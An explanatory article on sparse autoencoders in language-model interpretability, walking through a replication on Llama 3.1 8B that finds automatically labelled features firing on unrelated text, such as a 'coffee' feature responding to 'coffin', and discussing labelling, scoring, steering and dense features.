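# Sparse autoencoder features that fire on unrelated text: the coffee feature that responds to coffins

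## What is a feature, and where does its label come from?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to split a language model's internal activity into thousands or millions of separate units, called features. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside neural networks. Each feature responds to some texts and stays at zero on most others. It usually has a short label, such as "references to coffee", which another language model wrote after seeing texts that activate the feature. Some features also respond to text that their label does not cover, so an active feature does not always mean that the labelled concept is present. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, report a coffee feature that responds to the word "coffin".

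### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that was already there:

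$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention's addition but before the MLP's. This running vector is called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that because every step is an addition, the residual stream at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything earlier components added. Halfway through the model, the vector at the word "bank" therefore mixes information about the word itself with whatever attention has brought in from the words before it.

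### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

These numbers are often hard to interpret one at a time because a neuron, a single unit of the network, can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, an early SAE study from the AI company Anthropic, mention a neuron in an image model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In their own small language model, they found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

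The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that partly overlap. In a space of $d$ dimensions, at most $d$ directions can be at right angles to one another, but when $d$ is in the thousands, far more can be almost at right angles. The overlap does little harm if the concepts are sparse, meaning that only a few occur at once. Each neuron then helps store many concepts, so it looks incoherent on its own.

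Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models, and polysemantic neurons don't prove it. Bricken and colleagues give a small counterexample in which a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and four inputs A, B, C and D that never occur together, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict the token after A exactly, but the other inputs each leave three possible tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires on both A and B, every input leaves two possible tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two unrelated inputs, even though this model has no superposition.

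### How a sparse autoencoder works

If concepts lie along directions, the task is to find the directions. An SAE attempts this by rebuilding the model's vectors from a few active units out of many. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. Their SAE has an encoder, which turns the model's vector $x$ into feature activations:

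$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$W_{enc}$ is a matrix with one row per feature, $b_{enc}$ is a vector of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A feature fires when its entry in $f(x)$ is above zero. A decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activation:

$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

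where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, a column of the decoder matrix. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over a large body of text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which increases in proportion to the strength of each active feature, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length $\|d_i\|$ because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty without becoming any sparser, by shrinking its activations and lengthening its directions to compensate.

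SAEs come in several variants. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets any value at or below that threshold to zero.

In an invented example with three dimensions and four features, the directions are $(1,0,0)$ for coffee, $(0,1,0)$ for music, $(0,0,1)$ for French and $(-0.6,-0.8,0)$ for program code. Four directions cannot all be at right angles in three dimensions, and here code overlaps with coffee and music. The encoder uses these same directions, with all offsets at zero. A feature's activation is then the sum of the products of matching entries in the input and the feature's direction, or zero if that sum is negative.

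| Text | Vector $x$ | Coffee | Music | French | Code | Rebuilt vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text about coffee | (2, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | (2, 0, 1) |
| Program code | (−1.2, −1.6, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | (−1.2, −1.6, 0) |
| Code for a coffee machine | (0.8, −1.6, 0) | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | (0.32, −0.64, 0) |

For the French text about coffee, the code feature's sum is −1.2, which ReLU turns into zero, and the SAE rebuilds the vector exactly. It also succeeds on plain program code. It fails on the coffee machine example, whose vector contains coffee and code, each at strength 2. The two directions partly cancel, so the SAE computes a strength of only 0.8 for each, and the squared error is about 1.15. The scheme works as long as concepts with overlapping directions rarely appear together.

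Real SAEs are much larger, and their reconstructions are approximate. The largest one that Templeton and colleagues trained has about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 of them fire on a given token. The rebuilt vectors account for at least 65% of the variance in the model's original activity at that layer, so they miss up to 35%.

The literature uses the word "feature" in two ways. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure inside the model that predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it, so a match with a concept is part of the definition. Ronge and colleagues use the word for any unit of an SAE. Under this second definition, whether a feature corresponds to a human concept has to be tested, because the loss above rewards accurate reconstruction from few units and contains no term for meaning.

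### How a feature gets its label

Training yields numbered features without names. People cannot inspect millions of them by hand, so language models name them. The method dates to 2023, when OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write and score a description of every neuron in the much smaller GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open version for SAE features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). It runs in three steps.

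1. **Collect texts.** They ran the model over 10 million tokens of text, in stretches of 256 tokens, and recorded where each feature fired. In one SAE with 131,000 features per layer, about 15% never fired on this sample, so there was nothing to base a label on.
2. **Write the label.** A language model (Llama 3.1 70B Instruct) received 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each on which the feature fires, with the firing tokens highlighted and their activations listed. It replied with a short description of what they have in common.
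3. **Score the label.** A language model received the label and further excerpts, without the activations, and had to predict from the label where the feature fires.

The prediction can take several forms. In simulation, the scoring model predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. In detection, it predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in each excerpt. In fuzzing, it receives excerpts with certain tokens marked and predicts whether the feature fires on those tokens.

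The label depends heavily on which excerpts go into the second step. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from only the strongest activations tend to be specific but fail to describe the rest of the feature's behaviour, while excerpts drawn evenly from all strengths can produce labels too broad to mean much. EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, illustrates the trade-off with a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" covers every firing but also matches many sentences on which the feature doesn't fire. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" matches only text on which the feature fires, but it misses every case with "won't".

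Two competent labelling models can also describe the same feature differently. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, has a page for feature 9781 of an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small at layer 8. This feature fires on about 0.019% of tokens, or one in 5,300, and its direction makes "beans", "brewed" and "drinkers" more likely as the model's next token. GPT-3.5 Turbo described it as "mentions of coffee-related words", and GPT-4o mini as "references to coffee and coffee-related establishments". Both used the same procedure, Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*, an adaptation of OpenAI's 2023 method. Both labels cover "espresso", but only GPT-4o mini's covers a sentence that names a café chain and contains no word for coffee.

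Other coffee features on Neuronpedia also have two differing labels. For a feature at layer 5, one model's label is "mentions of coffee-related terms", while the other's centres on occurrences of the word "coffee", and so describes spelling as much as meaning. A feature at layer 0 has the labels "mentions of coffee" and "mentions of coffee and related beverages", and the second could be read as including tea or not. Neuronpedia warns that automatic labelling often fails to label a feature accurately.

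Scores are meant to catch bad labels, but it can be possible to score well without reading the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for 500 random features, all from the same layer-8 SAE as the coffee feature above. The excerpts on which a feature fires are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation is exactly in the middle. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without using the label, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, where 0.5 is chance. Language models that were given the labels reached 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code because the site does not store them, and if the false marks are placed at random instead, the rule's accuracy falls to 0.880. There was also little sign that the language models used this shortcut, though only 16 items per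 model could have revealed it. The models were probably reading the labels, but a score of 0.84 on such excerpts cannot establish this by itself. Chen recommends publishing every score next to the best result that a rule can get without the label.

Ronge and colleagues stress that a feature's label comes entirely from the texts on which the feature fires. This is an inherent limit of the procedure, because the label isn't based on what the feature does to the model's output.

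### Steering and error rates

Researchers study how a feature affects output by steering, which means changing the feature's strength inside the model and observing how the generated text changes. When Templeton and colleagues fixed a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest normal activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. When they set a transit infrastructure feature to five times its maximum and asked how to get to a nearby grocery store, the model suggested walking across a bridge. Both effects fit the features' labels, even though the labels came from input texts alone.

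Checking a feature's label against its inputs requires error rates. Suppose 100 of 1,000 excerpts mention coffee, and a coffee feature fires on 80 of those and on 45 of the other 900.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of inputs containing the concept on which the feature fires: 80 out of 100, or 80%.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of inputs without the concept on which it fires anyway: 45 out of 900, or 5%.
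- **Precision** is the share of its firings that are correct: 80 out of 125, or 64%. Anthropic's papers call this "specificity", a word that means something else in medical statistics.

EleutherAI uses these terms the other way around, treating the label as the classifier and the feature's firing as the thing to predict. What it calls a label's recall is therefore the feature's precision. Saying that a label is too narrow or that its feature fires too widely describes the same mismatch.

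These rates matter most when someone uses a feature in practice. Bricken and colleagues listed monitoring a network for the activation of a specific feature as one use of a good decomposition. The simplest such monitor, a feature-presence monitor, raises an alarm when the activation of a chosen feature passes a threshold. The same three rates describe the monitor if we count alarms instead of firings.

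### When does a unit represent a concept?

Ronge and colleagues take their standard from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, proposes that a part of a model represents a concept if it meets two conditions:

- **Coactivation:** the part becomes active when the model meets instances of the concept.
- **Functional role:** removing or manipulating the part takes away or changes the role that the concept plays in the model's prediction.

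Freiesleben's example is addition. A part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if the network can no longer solve ordinary sums once that part is removed. Similarly, a coffee feature in an SAE must fire reliably when coffee comes up in the input, and turning it up or down must change how coffee figures in the output. A feature can meet one condition without the other. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model produce words related to reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. Freiesleben doubted that individual units of a network usually meet both conditions, though his evidence came mainly from neurons and other built-in parts of networks, which SAEs were meant to improve on.

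Read literally, the coactivation condition requires only sensitivity, meaning that the unit fires when the concept is present. A unit that fired on every token would pass. Freiesleben presumably did not intend this, since he also counts the ability to tell where a concept does not apply as part of having learned it. Templeton and colleagues instead test whether the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, and they concede that they found sensitivity harder to measure. Someone who relies on a feature as a monitor needs the feature to pass both tests. A coffee feature that fires on every mention of coffee, steers the model towards coffee, and also fires on "coffin" meets Freiesleben's two conditions as written, but it would raise false alarms on text about coffins.

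## What did the coffee feature respond to?

The coffin example comes from a replication by Ronge and colleagues, who wanted to know whether the results that Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found on Claude also hold for a model that outsiders can inspect. They repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used existing SAEs from Llama Scope, a public set with one SAE for the residual stream after each layer. Each SAE has 32,768 features, for a total of about a million.

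Ronge and colleagues name OpenAI's o4-mini as the model that wrote the labels, but Neuronpedia's pages for two of the study's coffee features credit GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. The discrepancy doesn't affect the activations below, though it would matter when asking whether a better labelling model would have avoided the bad labels.

Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand and do not claim that they are representative. They argue that a method meant for safety-critical use should not have failures this easy to find. A handful of cases supports that argument and suggests that relying on unchecked labels is risky, but it can't establish how common such features are in Llama Scope. Results from one model and one family of SAEs also may not carry over to others.

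### The layer-29 feature and the word "coffin"

Feature 30028 in layer 29, close to the model's output, is labeled "references to coffee". Ronge and colleagues tested it on a short made-up passage in two halves. The first half describes a coffeeshop as a place people visit every day. The second, which has nothing to do with coffee, describes coffins as symbols of respect and remembrance. The feature fired on the "coff" in both "coffeeshop" and "coffin".

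Ronge and colleagues then steered the feature on the prompt "He told me that, at the funeral, five people lowered the". Without steering, Llama continued with "coffin into the grave". With a steering coefficient of −20, it continued with "casket into the ground", and they report that "coffin" did not appear in the rest of the text.

Turning the feature down replaced the word "coffin" with a synonym that is spelled differently. The steered text still has people lowering a box into the ground, and it goes on to mention a mother's death, whereas turning down a feature for burial should have moved the text towards another subject. The feature doesn't fit coffee either, because turning down a coffee feature shouldn't have affected a sentence about a funeral. Coffee and coffins have little in common apart from their first four letters, so Ronge and colleagues conclude that the feature represents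 the string "coff".

Turning the feature up gives a result that fits this conclusion but doesn't prove it. After "My favorite drink is", Llama normally names a margarita, but with feature 30028 at a coefficient of 10, 20 or 30, it names coffee. Either a coffee feature or a feature for words starting with "coff" would do that, because "coffee" is the obvious "coff" word for a drink. Turning the feature up on the funeral prompt would help to separate the two explanations, since a coffee feature should make Llama mention coffee, while a spelling feature should keep the coffin. Ronge and colleagues do not report that test.

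The change from "coffin" to "casket" is also weaker evidence than it looks. The two words are almost interchangeable in that sentence, and Llama was sampling its words partly at random (at a temperature of 0.5), so small disturbances can easily change the wording. Ronge and colleagues fixed the random seed, yet they print two different unsteered continuations of "My favorite drink is", one about recipes for mojitos and the other about memories of drinking them. They also don't report a control, such as steering equally strongly along an unrelated direction. Measuring the probability of "coffin" with and without steering, for this feature and for several random ones, would be more convincing. These problems don't affect the finding that the feature fires on "coffin" in the test passage.

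### What does a coefficient of −20 mean?

Ronge and colleagues describe their steering in two ways. In the main text, they take the feature's normal contribution to the rebuilt vector and add that same contribution multiplied by the coefficient $c$. In the appendix, the coefficient multiplies the feature's direction itself. Using $f_i(x)$ for the feature's activation, $d_i$ for its direction and $h$ for the residual stream, the two descriptions are:

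$$\text{main text:}\quad f_i(x)\,d_i \;\rightarrow\; (1+c)\,f_i(x)\,d_i$$

$$\text{appendix:}\quad h \;\rightarrow\; h + c\,d_i$$

In the main text's description, steering does nothing at tokens where the feature is at zero, and a coefficient of −1 is enough to remove the feature completely. The appendix instead describes steering that makes the same change at every token, whether or not the feature fires there.

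The appendix's version fits the results better. Neither the funeral prompt nor "My favorite drink is" contains "coff", so a spelling feature should have had no activation to multiply in either prompt. Yet steering changed the output both times. The main text's version could still be correct if the feature fires on some other token in the prompt. For example, Llama puts an invisible marker at the start of every text, and Ronge and colleagues found that one of their other coffee features fires on it about as strongly as on coffee words.

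If the appendix is right, the strength of a coefficient's effect depends on the size of the model's vectors at that layer, so the −20 in layer 29 isn't directly comparable to the 2 and −2 that Ronge and colleagues used on a feature in layer 18.

### Is "coff" a token?

The spelling explanation also depends on how Llama's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, divides these words. A model that receives "coffee" as one token does not receive its separate letters. Llama has such tokens, since the output tokens that Neuronpedia lists for a coffee feature in layer 18 include "coffee" and "Coffee", each with and without a leading space. A feature tied to the piece "coff" should therefore not fire on "coffee", but only where the tokenizer splits a less common word into "coff" and a remainder.

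Ronge and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether feature 30028 fires on the word "coffee". In the main text, they write that it fires on "coffee" and related terms, and also on "coff" more generally. In the appendix, they run it on a passage about a barista that contains "coffee", "espresso" and "cappuccinos", and report that it does not fire on or around the coffee terms. They explain this by noting that "coffee" is its own token. If the appendix is right, the feature is a much worse coffee detector than the coffin example suggests, because it also misses ordinary mentions of coffee.

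Ronge and colleagues do not show how Llama splits "coffin" or "coffeeshop" into tokens. "Coff" may be a separate token, because it appears in the garbled text that Llama produces under heavy steering, once on its own and once joined to "Leaf". If "coffin" is a single token, the feature is responding to several different tokens with similar spellings, and the claim about one shared string would need rewording, but the label would be just as wrong.

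### The well-behaved feature in layer 18

Ronge and colleagues also present a coffee feature that performed well, feature 9463 in layer 18, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms". On the barista passage it fires on "coffee", "espresso" and words close to them, but misses "portafilter", "ristretto" and "crema". It also fires on the coffee terms in German and Japanese translations, which a separate translation model produced and native speakers checked. The Japanese result is good evidence that the feature doesn't respond only to spelling, since Japanese script shares no letters with English.

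Ronge and colleagues next tested whether the feature's activation increases with relevance. They used a four-step scale from Templeton and colleagues, who had used it to grade texts on which a feature fires. Ronge and colleagues instead chose four sentences for each step before measuring the activations. The sentences ranged from polar ice caps (irrelevant) through people chatting in bistros (vaguely related) and a macchiato in place of hot chocolate (loosely related) to a cappuccino in a coffeehouse (a clean match). Both the highest activation and the average of the non-zero activations rose at every step.

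This shows that the feature responds more to coffee than to ice caps. It can't show how the feature responds to words that look like "coffee", because the irrelevant sentences are about quantum physics, Mesopotamian irrigation, satellite images and beetles, and contain no such words. Feature 30028 would presumably not have fired on any of the four either. Averaging only the non-zero activations also hides how many tokens the feature fires on.

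Steering had the effect you would expect from the feature's label. At a coefficient of 2, Llama continued "My favorite drink is" with coffee, usually black, instead of a margarita. At −2, it completed a prompt about a Swedish breakfast item grown in Brazil with "100% natural" instead of "100% Arabica coffee". On this evidence, feature 9463 comes close to meeting both of Freiesleben's conditions for representing a concept.

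The feature looks less precise on a list of short phrases in the appendix. Ronge and colleagues wrote the list to test whether the feature needs context, and found that it doesn't, since it fires on "coffee" even after a string of random letters. But the shading that marks its activations also covers "efe" in "Covfefe", a nonsense word from a 2017 tweet by Donald Trump, and "ffe" in the middle of "njowdcoffeekd". It appears to cover the "off" in "Coffin" too. Ronge and colleagues mention that the feature fires on tokens that make up coffee-related terms, but they do not discuss "Coffin". They also give no numbers for these phrases, so the response may be much weaker than the one to "coffee". A weak response would cause a false alarm in a monitor that counts any firing, but not in one with a high enough threshold.

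If the shading covers part of "Coffin", the study's best example of a specific coffee feature has some of the same fault as its worst. The relevance test did not detect this because it included no words that look like "coffee".

### Same label, different behaviour

Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features across the 32 layers with "coffee" in their labels. They single out three with the same label, "references to coffee", including feature 30028. The table compares the three on the barista passage and on the prompt "My favorite drink is".

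| Test | Layer 6, feature 25623 | Layer 19, feature 12587 | Layer 29, feature 30028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barista passage | Fires on and around coffee terms | Fires on and around coffee terms | Does not fire on coffee terms |
| Steering at 2 | Margarita, then a mention of coffee drinks | Margarita, no coffee | Margarita, no coffee |
| Steering at 5 | Broken text, mostly the word "coffee" | Fluent text about coffee | Margarita, no coffee |
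| Steering at 10 | Broken text | Fluent text about coffee | Fluent text about coffee |
| Steering at 30 | Broken text | Broken text about shops, grounds and beans | Fluent text about coffee |

Some of the differences in steering may have nothing to do with what the features represent. A change in layer 6 passes through many more layers before reaching the output than a change in layer 29 does, and the same coefficient may not push equally hard in both. The difference on the barista passage is harder to explain this way, since two of the features fire on coffee words and the third doesn't. Someone choosing between the features by label couldn't tell which ones do.

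Identical labels are more common than these three features suggest. In the study's list, features in layers 7 and 23 also have feature 9463's label, "mentions of coffee and related terms", and four features share the label "references to coffee and coffee-related establishments". The layer-7 feature's direct effect on the output looks quite unlike that of feature 9463. According to Neuronpedia, the tokens it promotes most include "amaz", "onus" and "zimmer". This is only weak evidence about the feature's meaning, because later layers can transform an early feature's direction before it affects the output.

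Feature 22048 in layer 1, labelled "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins", is the only one on the list whose label mentions coffins. Automatic labelling can therefore pick up the overlap, presumably when both words appear in the excerpts that the labelling model receives. Other features on the list may also respond to coffins, but Ronge and colleagues report the coffin test for only two features, 30028 and 9463.

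They ran all the features with "coffee" in the label on a list of coffee-related terms. Every feature fired on at least one token, but often on fewer than its label suggests. A layer-27 feature with the broad label "words related to coffee" fired only on "frappuccino" and "arabica", and only five features fired on "macchiato". Among the features they checked on "cappuccino", those that fired did so only on the token "app". They do not report whether those features also fire on "app" in unrelated words.

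### Five coffee features in one layer

Layer 18 alone has five features with "coffee" in the label. One benign explanation is feature splitting. A larger SAE has room for finer distinctions, so a broad feature in a small SAE can split into several narrow ones. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest SAE, two in the next size up and eleven in the largest. If the five coffee features arose this way, each should respond most to a different aspect of coffee.

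To test this, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to fit each label. "Merlot" and "Flat white" went with wine and coffee, "Latte art" with café culture, and "Espresso diplomacy" with coffee's cultural significance. They rescaled the activations to make strong and weak features comparable, then added them up for each list. In the table, each row is a feature, each column is the list of terms for one feature's label, and bold marks the highest value in each column.

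| Feature and shortened label | Terms for 7546 | Terms for 9463 | Terms for 15276 | Terms for 17350 | Terms for 28590 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7546: wine and coffee | 0.48 | 0 | 1.12 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 9463: coffee and related terms | 1.89 | **2.02** | 1.45 | 2.5 | **4.16** |
| 15276: coffee experiences | **3.38** | 1.81 | 0.86 | 2.43 | 2.68 |
| 17350: cafés and coffee culture | 2.58 | 1.15 | **1.81** | **4.18** | 3.35 |
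| 28590: cultural significance | 0 | 1.69 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 1.09 |

If the labels separated the features well, the bold numbers would run down the diagonal. Ronge and colleagues see no clear separation, although features 9463 and 17350 do score highest on the terms that match their labels. Two or more matches out of five would occur about one time in four even if every feature were equally likely to come top in each column.

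A weakness of the test is that it used only single words and very short phrases. Feature 7546, the wine and coffee feature, depends heavily on context. It fires on words that follow "cup of" or "drank", including "poison" in "cup of poison", but not on "coffee" alone. A list of drinks without surrounding sentences was bound to give it a low score. Its label is still misleading, because it includes coffee and leaves out the context the feature depends on.

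Steering distinguishes the five features better than the word lists do, and Ronge and colleagues suggest relying on it more than on labels. At a coefficient of 2, features 9463, 15276 and 17350 all change the favourite drink to coffee, while 7546 and 28590 leave it as a margarita. At a coefficient of 10, feature 7546 produces wine and beer.

Feature 28590 is labelled "references to coffee and its cultural significance", but it also seems closely related to tea. At a coefficient of 5, it makes Llama name coffee as its favourite drink and then list green, white and rooibos teas. At 30, the text breaks down into words from the tea trade such as "estate", "orthodox" and "leaf". On Neuronpedia, its direction promotes "tea" (0.25) almost as much as "coffee" (0.27). Ronge and colleagues do not comment on this, and their word lists could not have revealed it, because they chose all fifty terms to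 fit the labels and none is about tea.

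## Which other features fire far from their label?

"Coffee" and "coffin" share their first four letters. In other cases that Ronge and colleagues report, the text a feature is expected to fire on and the unrelated text it also fires on share a whole word, a turn of phrase, or nothing except that both are text. Some features in Claude also fire on inputs far from their usual examples, but Templeton and colleagues consider this a strength because the inputs share an idea.

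### Shared letters: Morocco and "morning"

Feature 6893 in layer 18 of Llama is labeled "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts". Ronge and colleagues ran it on a short passage about a man named Morrison, who spends his mornings in Morocco, eats morsels of pastry and reflects on his morals. The feature fired on "Morocco", but also on "moral" and other similarly spelled words. In the main text they attribute this to the letters "mor", but in an appendix caption they write that the feature fires on tokens that merely contain "or". Both could be true if the tokenizer splits some of these words after the "m", but they don't show how the words were tokenized.

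The passage is a weak test because all of it takes place in Morocco. By layer 18, attention may have carried information about the country to later words, so even a genuine Morocco feature could fire on "moral" here. Earlier words also affect another feature in the same study. Feature 17320 in layer 17, whose label covers coffee's origins and cultural significance, fires on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". A passage with "moral" and "morsel" but no mention of Morocco would have been a better test. The coffin passage has the same problem, since it opens in a coffeeshop.

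Steering gives better evidence, because the prompt "My day starts" has nothing to do with Morocco. Llama normally continues it with a cup of coffee and a glance at the news. With feature 6893 at a coefficient of 15, it writes "morning" three times in a few sentences and never mentions the country. A Morocco feature should have produced words like "Marrakesh" or "mint tea", so the result supports the spelling explanation. The coffee feature in layer 29 lacked this kind of test, in which a spelling feature and a meaning feature would produce different words.

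This result isn't conclusive, since "morning" is an obvious word to use after "My day starts", and there is no control to rule out that steering along an unrelated direction would also have produced it. On a second prompt, about a country in North Africa, Llama's answer changes from Algeria to Morocco at a coefficient of 10. Both explanations predict this change, so it doesn't help to decide between them.

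### One word, two senses: exposure

Feature 14711 in layer 18 has the label "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". It fires on "exposure" in sentences about loud noise, dangerous workplaces and new ideas, all of which fit the label. It also fires strongly where a photographer sets the exposure for a picture of a sunset. The label covers only two senses of the word, perhaps because the labelling model's excerpts contained only those two. The label "the word 'exposure'" would have covered all of these examples.

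At a coefficient of −10, the word "exposure" disappears from Llama's text about photography. Asked to complete a sentence about what a photographer's settings change, Llama normally writes "exposure", but the steered model writes about the way a picture looks. It still discusses shutter speed, aperture and ISO, so steering removes the word but not the topic, much as "casket" replaced "coffin".

The same steering has a less clear result on a prompt about chemical experiments. Llama's normal continuation recommends protective glasses, while the steered one recommends pouring chemicals out properly and knowing which acids and bases you are mixing. Ronge and colleagues read this as less emphasis on protection. The normal continuation doesn't contain the word "exposure", so if the effect is real, the feature represents some of the hazard meaning as well as the word. But they print only one continuation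 for each setting, and the steered text still includes advice to be careful. They leave open whether the feature combines several concepts, the label is wrong, or the steering failed.

A feature can be specific to one sense of a word. In their appendix, Templeton and colleagues list a Claude feature that they describe as the word "vulnerability" in the context of security vulnerabilities. If that is accurate, the feature shouldn't respond to emotional vulnerability, but they report no test of it on that sense, and Claude wrote most of the descriptions in the list.

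### A shared phrase: "cup of poison"

Feature 7546 in layer 18, the wine and coffee feature, fires only after "cup of" or "drank". Ronge and colleagues tested it on pairs of phrases that differ in one word, such as "cup of coffee" and "cup of poison", or "We drank coffee" and "We drank poison". They also tried "coffee" and "poison" alone and after strings of random letters. Swapping coffee for poison didn't change whether the feature fired, so the phrase seems to trigger it rather than the drink.

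A more charitable reading is that the feature stands for something a person drinks. It would then be right to fire on "poison" in "We drank poison", and the label would be wrong. The steering results fit this reading fairly well. At a coefficient of 5, half the strength that produces wine and beer, Llama names a glass of cold water as its favourite drink. We would have no particular reason to expect water from a feature for the words "cup of". Phrases such as "a cup of flour" or "she drank in the view" could separate the two readings, but the list doesn't include them.

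Of all the cases in the study, this one comes closest to harmful content. Someone inspecting the active features on a sentence about a person drinking poison would see this feature's label, which is about wine and coffee and doesn't suggest danger. But the evidence comes only from phrases a few words long, so we don't know how the feature behaves on realistic text about poisoning.

### Features that fire on almost every token

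Feature 3179 in layer 15 is labeled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts", but it fires on 96.67% of all tokens. Ronge and colleagues list five more features that fire on over 90%, including ones with labels about financial regulation (96.55%), numerical data (94.95%) and accountability in institutions (93.88%). Another of the five, in layer 1, has a label about formatting symbols in programming and markup languages. They find its rate of 93.80% less surprising, but it is unclear why, since most text is not made of formatting symbols.

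Suppose that one token in 1,000 belongs to a discussion of climate change, and that feature 3179 fires on every such token. It also fires on about 966 of the other 999, so its precision is about 0.1%, almost the same as picking tokens at random. The feature might still respond more strongly to climate change than to other subjects, in which case a high activation threshold would make it useful. Ronge and colleagues report how often the feature fires, but not how strongly it fires on different texts.

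They describe these activations as spurious. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025), from the year before, defends dense features in general. It examines features that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to find out whether they are an accident of SAE training or reflect something in the model.

To find out, they took an SAE from layer 25 and identified the directions that its dense features cover. They set the model's activity along those directions to zero and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense features. As a control, they removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, and dense features appeared again. This held for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 features. Dense features therefore come from particular directions in the residual stream.

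Many dense features also come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A likely reason is that a feature's activation can't go below zero, so an SAE needs two features to follow a quantity that varies in both directions. Sun and colleagues then looked for what the features do and found several functions:

- **Position.** Some features follow how far a token is from the start of its sentence, its paragraph or the whole text. A model always needs this information, for example to predict where a full stop belongs.
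- **Type of word.** Some features in early layers separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the" and "in".
- **Uncertainty.** Some features in the final layers barely affect which token comes next, but affect how widely the model spreads its predictions.
- **First letter.** Some features in the last layer raise or lower the probability of many next tokens that begin with the same letter.
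- **Current topic.** Some features in the middle layers appear to follow whatever a text is about at that point, so their meaning changes from one text to another.

Features that track the current topic are the hardest to label. One pair in layer 12 switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one feature or the other and asked a language model to judge which feature's examples the output resembled. The judge found 4.3% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text and 71.1% when they came from other texts. If these features do track the current topic, any label that names a fixed topic is incorrect and will look wrong in the next document. Sun and colleagues concede that the features could instead have a constant meaning that is too abstract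 to describe.

Besides the dense first-letter features, the study reports rarer ones that promote tokens starting with two particular letters, such as "br". These features affect the spelling of the next token, whereas the Morocco feature fires on the current token. Still, they show that a feature tied to letters can serve a function in the model.

None of this makes the label on feature 3179 accurate. Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense features they found, and they suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of ordinary features. They studied Gemma and GPT-2, not Llama, and their 10% cut-off is far below feature 3179's firing rate of 96.67%. If feature 3179 turned out to follow a token's position or the model's uncertainty, it would be a real part of how Llama works, but still useless for finding text about climate change. Ronge and colleagues' claim that the firing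 has nothing to do with the label is therefore compatible with Sun and colleagues' claim that dense features are not training noise.

### Features that respond to the start of a text

Ronge and colleagues list eight features that reach their maximum activation only on Llama's invisible start-of-text token, sometimes orders of magnitude above their response to ordinary words. One in layer 20, labeled "phrases related to weight loss and body shaping techniques", reaches 100.5 on the start token. Another in the same layer, with a label about monetary values, reaches 156.

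Unlike dense features, these features may fire on little else. Their labels can even be right about ordinary words. With the monetary feature at −10, Llama still writes about an upcoming meeting of the US Federal Reserve, but leaves out the interest rates and percentages it normally gives. Ronge and colleagues found that steering such features often changes the output in ways that fit their labels, although the model becomes somewhat more erratic.

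A monitor that takes a feature's highest activation anywhere in a text would record 100.5 for the weight-loss feature on every text, whatever its subject, because the feature fires on the start token. If you know about this, you can easily fix it by leaving out that token. Templeton and colleagues also saw several features fire strongly on the start token in Claude, and excluded them when they ranked features by activation.

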